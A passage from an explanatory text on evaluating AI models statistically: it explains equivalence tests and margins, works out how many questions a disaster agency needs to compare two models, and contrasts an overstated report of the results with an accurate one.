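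To support a claim that two models are about equally good, a tester can use an equivalence test. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference and looks for evidence of one. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter and looks for evidence that it isn't. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, meaning the smallest difference that would matter.
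2. Test whether Model A's lead is smaller than the margin, and separately whether Model B's lead is.
3. Call the models equivalent within that margin only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5 per cent level, this happens when the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

In the example, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −6 to 10, which extends beyond the margin of ±5 points, so the test fails. The agency has shown neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent.

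The choice of margin depends on the decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next one was 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7. The agency might ask how many extra wrong answers per 100 it would accept to avoid paying for X's data. Evaluators seldom declare a margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none that had done so.

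A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that four models had significantly different scores in the two languages. The differences were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point equivalence margin, so the paper calls the scores "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

Jeong and colleagues called Grok 4.3's F1 scores in their rerun "comparable" to GPT-5.5's but did not report an equivalence test. Counting only the variation between runs, the 90 per cent interval for Grok's lead is roughly −0.01 to 0.03 on Irma and 0 to 0.04 on Harvey. The two models' scores would count as equivalent on both storms with a margin of 0.05, but on neither with a margin of 0.02. A margin of 0.05 seems too generous, since Grok's lead in the main test was no larger than that.

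### How many questions the agency needs

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If 100 questions give ±9 points, the number needed for ±3 is

100 × (9 ÷ 3)² = 900

This assumes that the new questions are like the old ones and no more closely related to each other.

Showing that two models are equivalent within ±3 points takes more than 900 questions. With 900, the 90 per cent interval is about ±2.5 points, so it fits inside the margin only if the observed difference is no more than half a point, or four questions. Two equally good models would score that close only about a quarter of the time.

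Singh gives a formula for the number of questions that should provide an 80 per cent chance of success when the models are equal. Here it gives about 1,450. But it allows for the interval crossing the margin on one side only. With equal models, chance can push it over either side, and 1,450 questions would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. With both sides included, the number is

100 × ((1.645 + 1.282) × 4.6 ÷ 3)² ≈ 2,000

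The 4.6 is the standard error, in points, with 100 questions (9 ÷ 1.96). The 1.645 comes from the 90 per cent interval, and the 1.282 from the 80 per cent chance of success.

The agency is unlikely to find 2,000 separate questions to ask about one flood. If a 10-point difference would not affect its decision, it could accept a margin of ±10 points, which would take only about 180 questions. It could also add questions about other floods, which would support a broader claim, but it would then need more questions in total because results within each flood are correlated. If neither option is practical, it can just report the interval.

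### Two reports of one result

Suppose the agency finishes its test without running Model B on X's data. Someone in a hurry might write this:

> Model A is better than Model B at analysing disaster posts, by 71 per cent to 60. When both models read the same posts, they did not differ significantly. The models are therefore equally capable, and Model A's lead comes entirely from its access to X. Any model with the same access would do as well, and agencies should expect the same advantage in the next disaster.

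The scores are correct, but the report treats a wide interval as proof of equality, assumes that Model B would gain as much from X's data as Model A did, and applies the results of one flood to every disaster. It also leaves out what each model could search and when the tests took place. A more accurate report need not be much longer:

> On 100 questions about last week's flood, Model A answered 71 correctly with the agency's file of posts and X Search, and Model B answered 60 with the file alone, a difference of 11 points (95 per cent interval 2 to 20). With the file alone, Model A answered 62, so X Search raised its score by 9 points (2 to 16). Without X Search, its lead over Model B was 2 points (−7 to 11), which does not show which model reads the posts better, or that they are equivalent within the 5-point margin we chose in advance. Without any posts, Model A answered 6 questions correctly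 and Model B answered 5. We did not test Model B with X's data, so we do not know how much it would gain. The scores are averages of three runs through each company's API on December 1 and 2, 2026, in alternating order. Usage records showed no searches in the runs with search off. All the questions are about one flood, and the results may differ for other floods.
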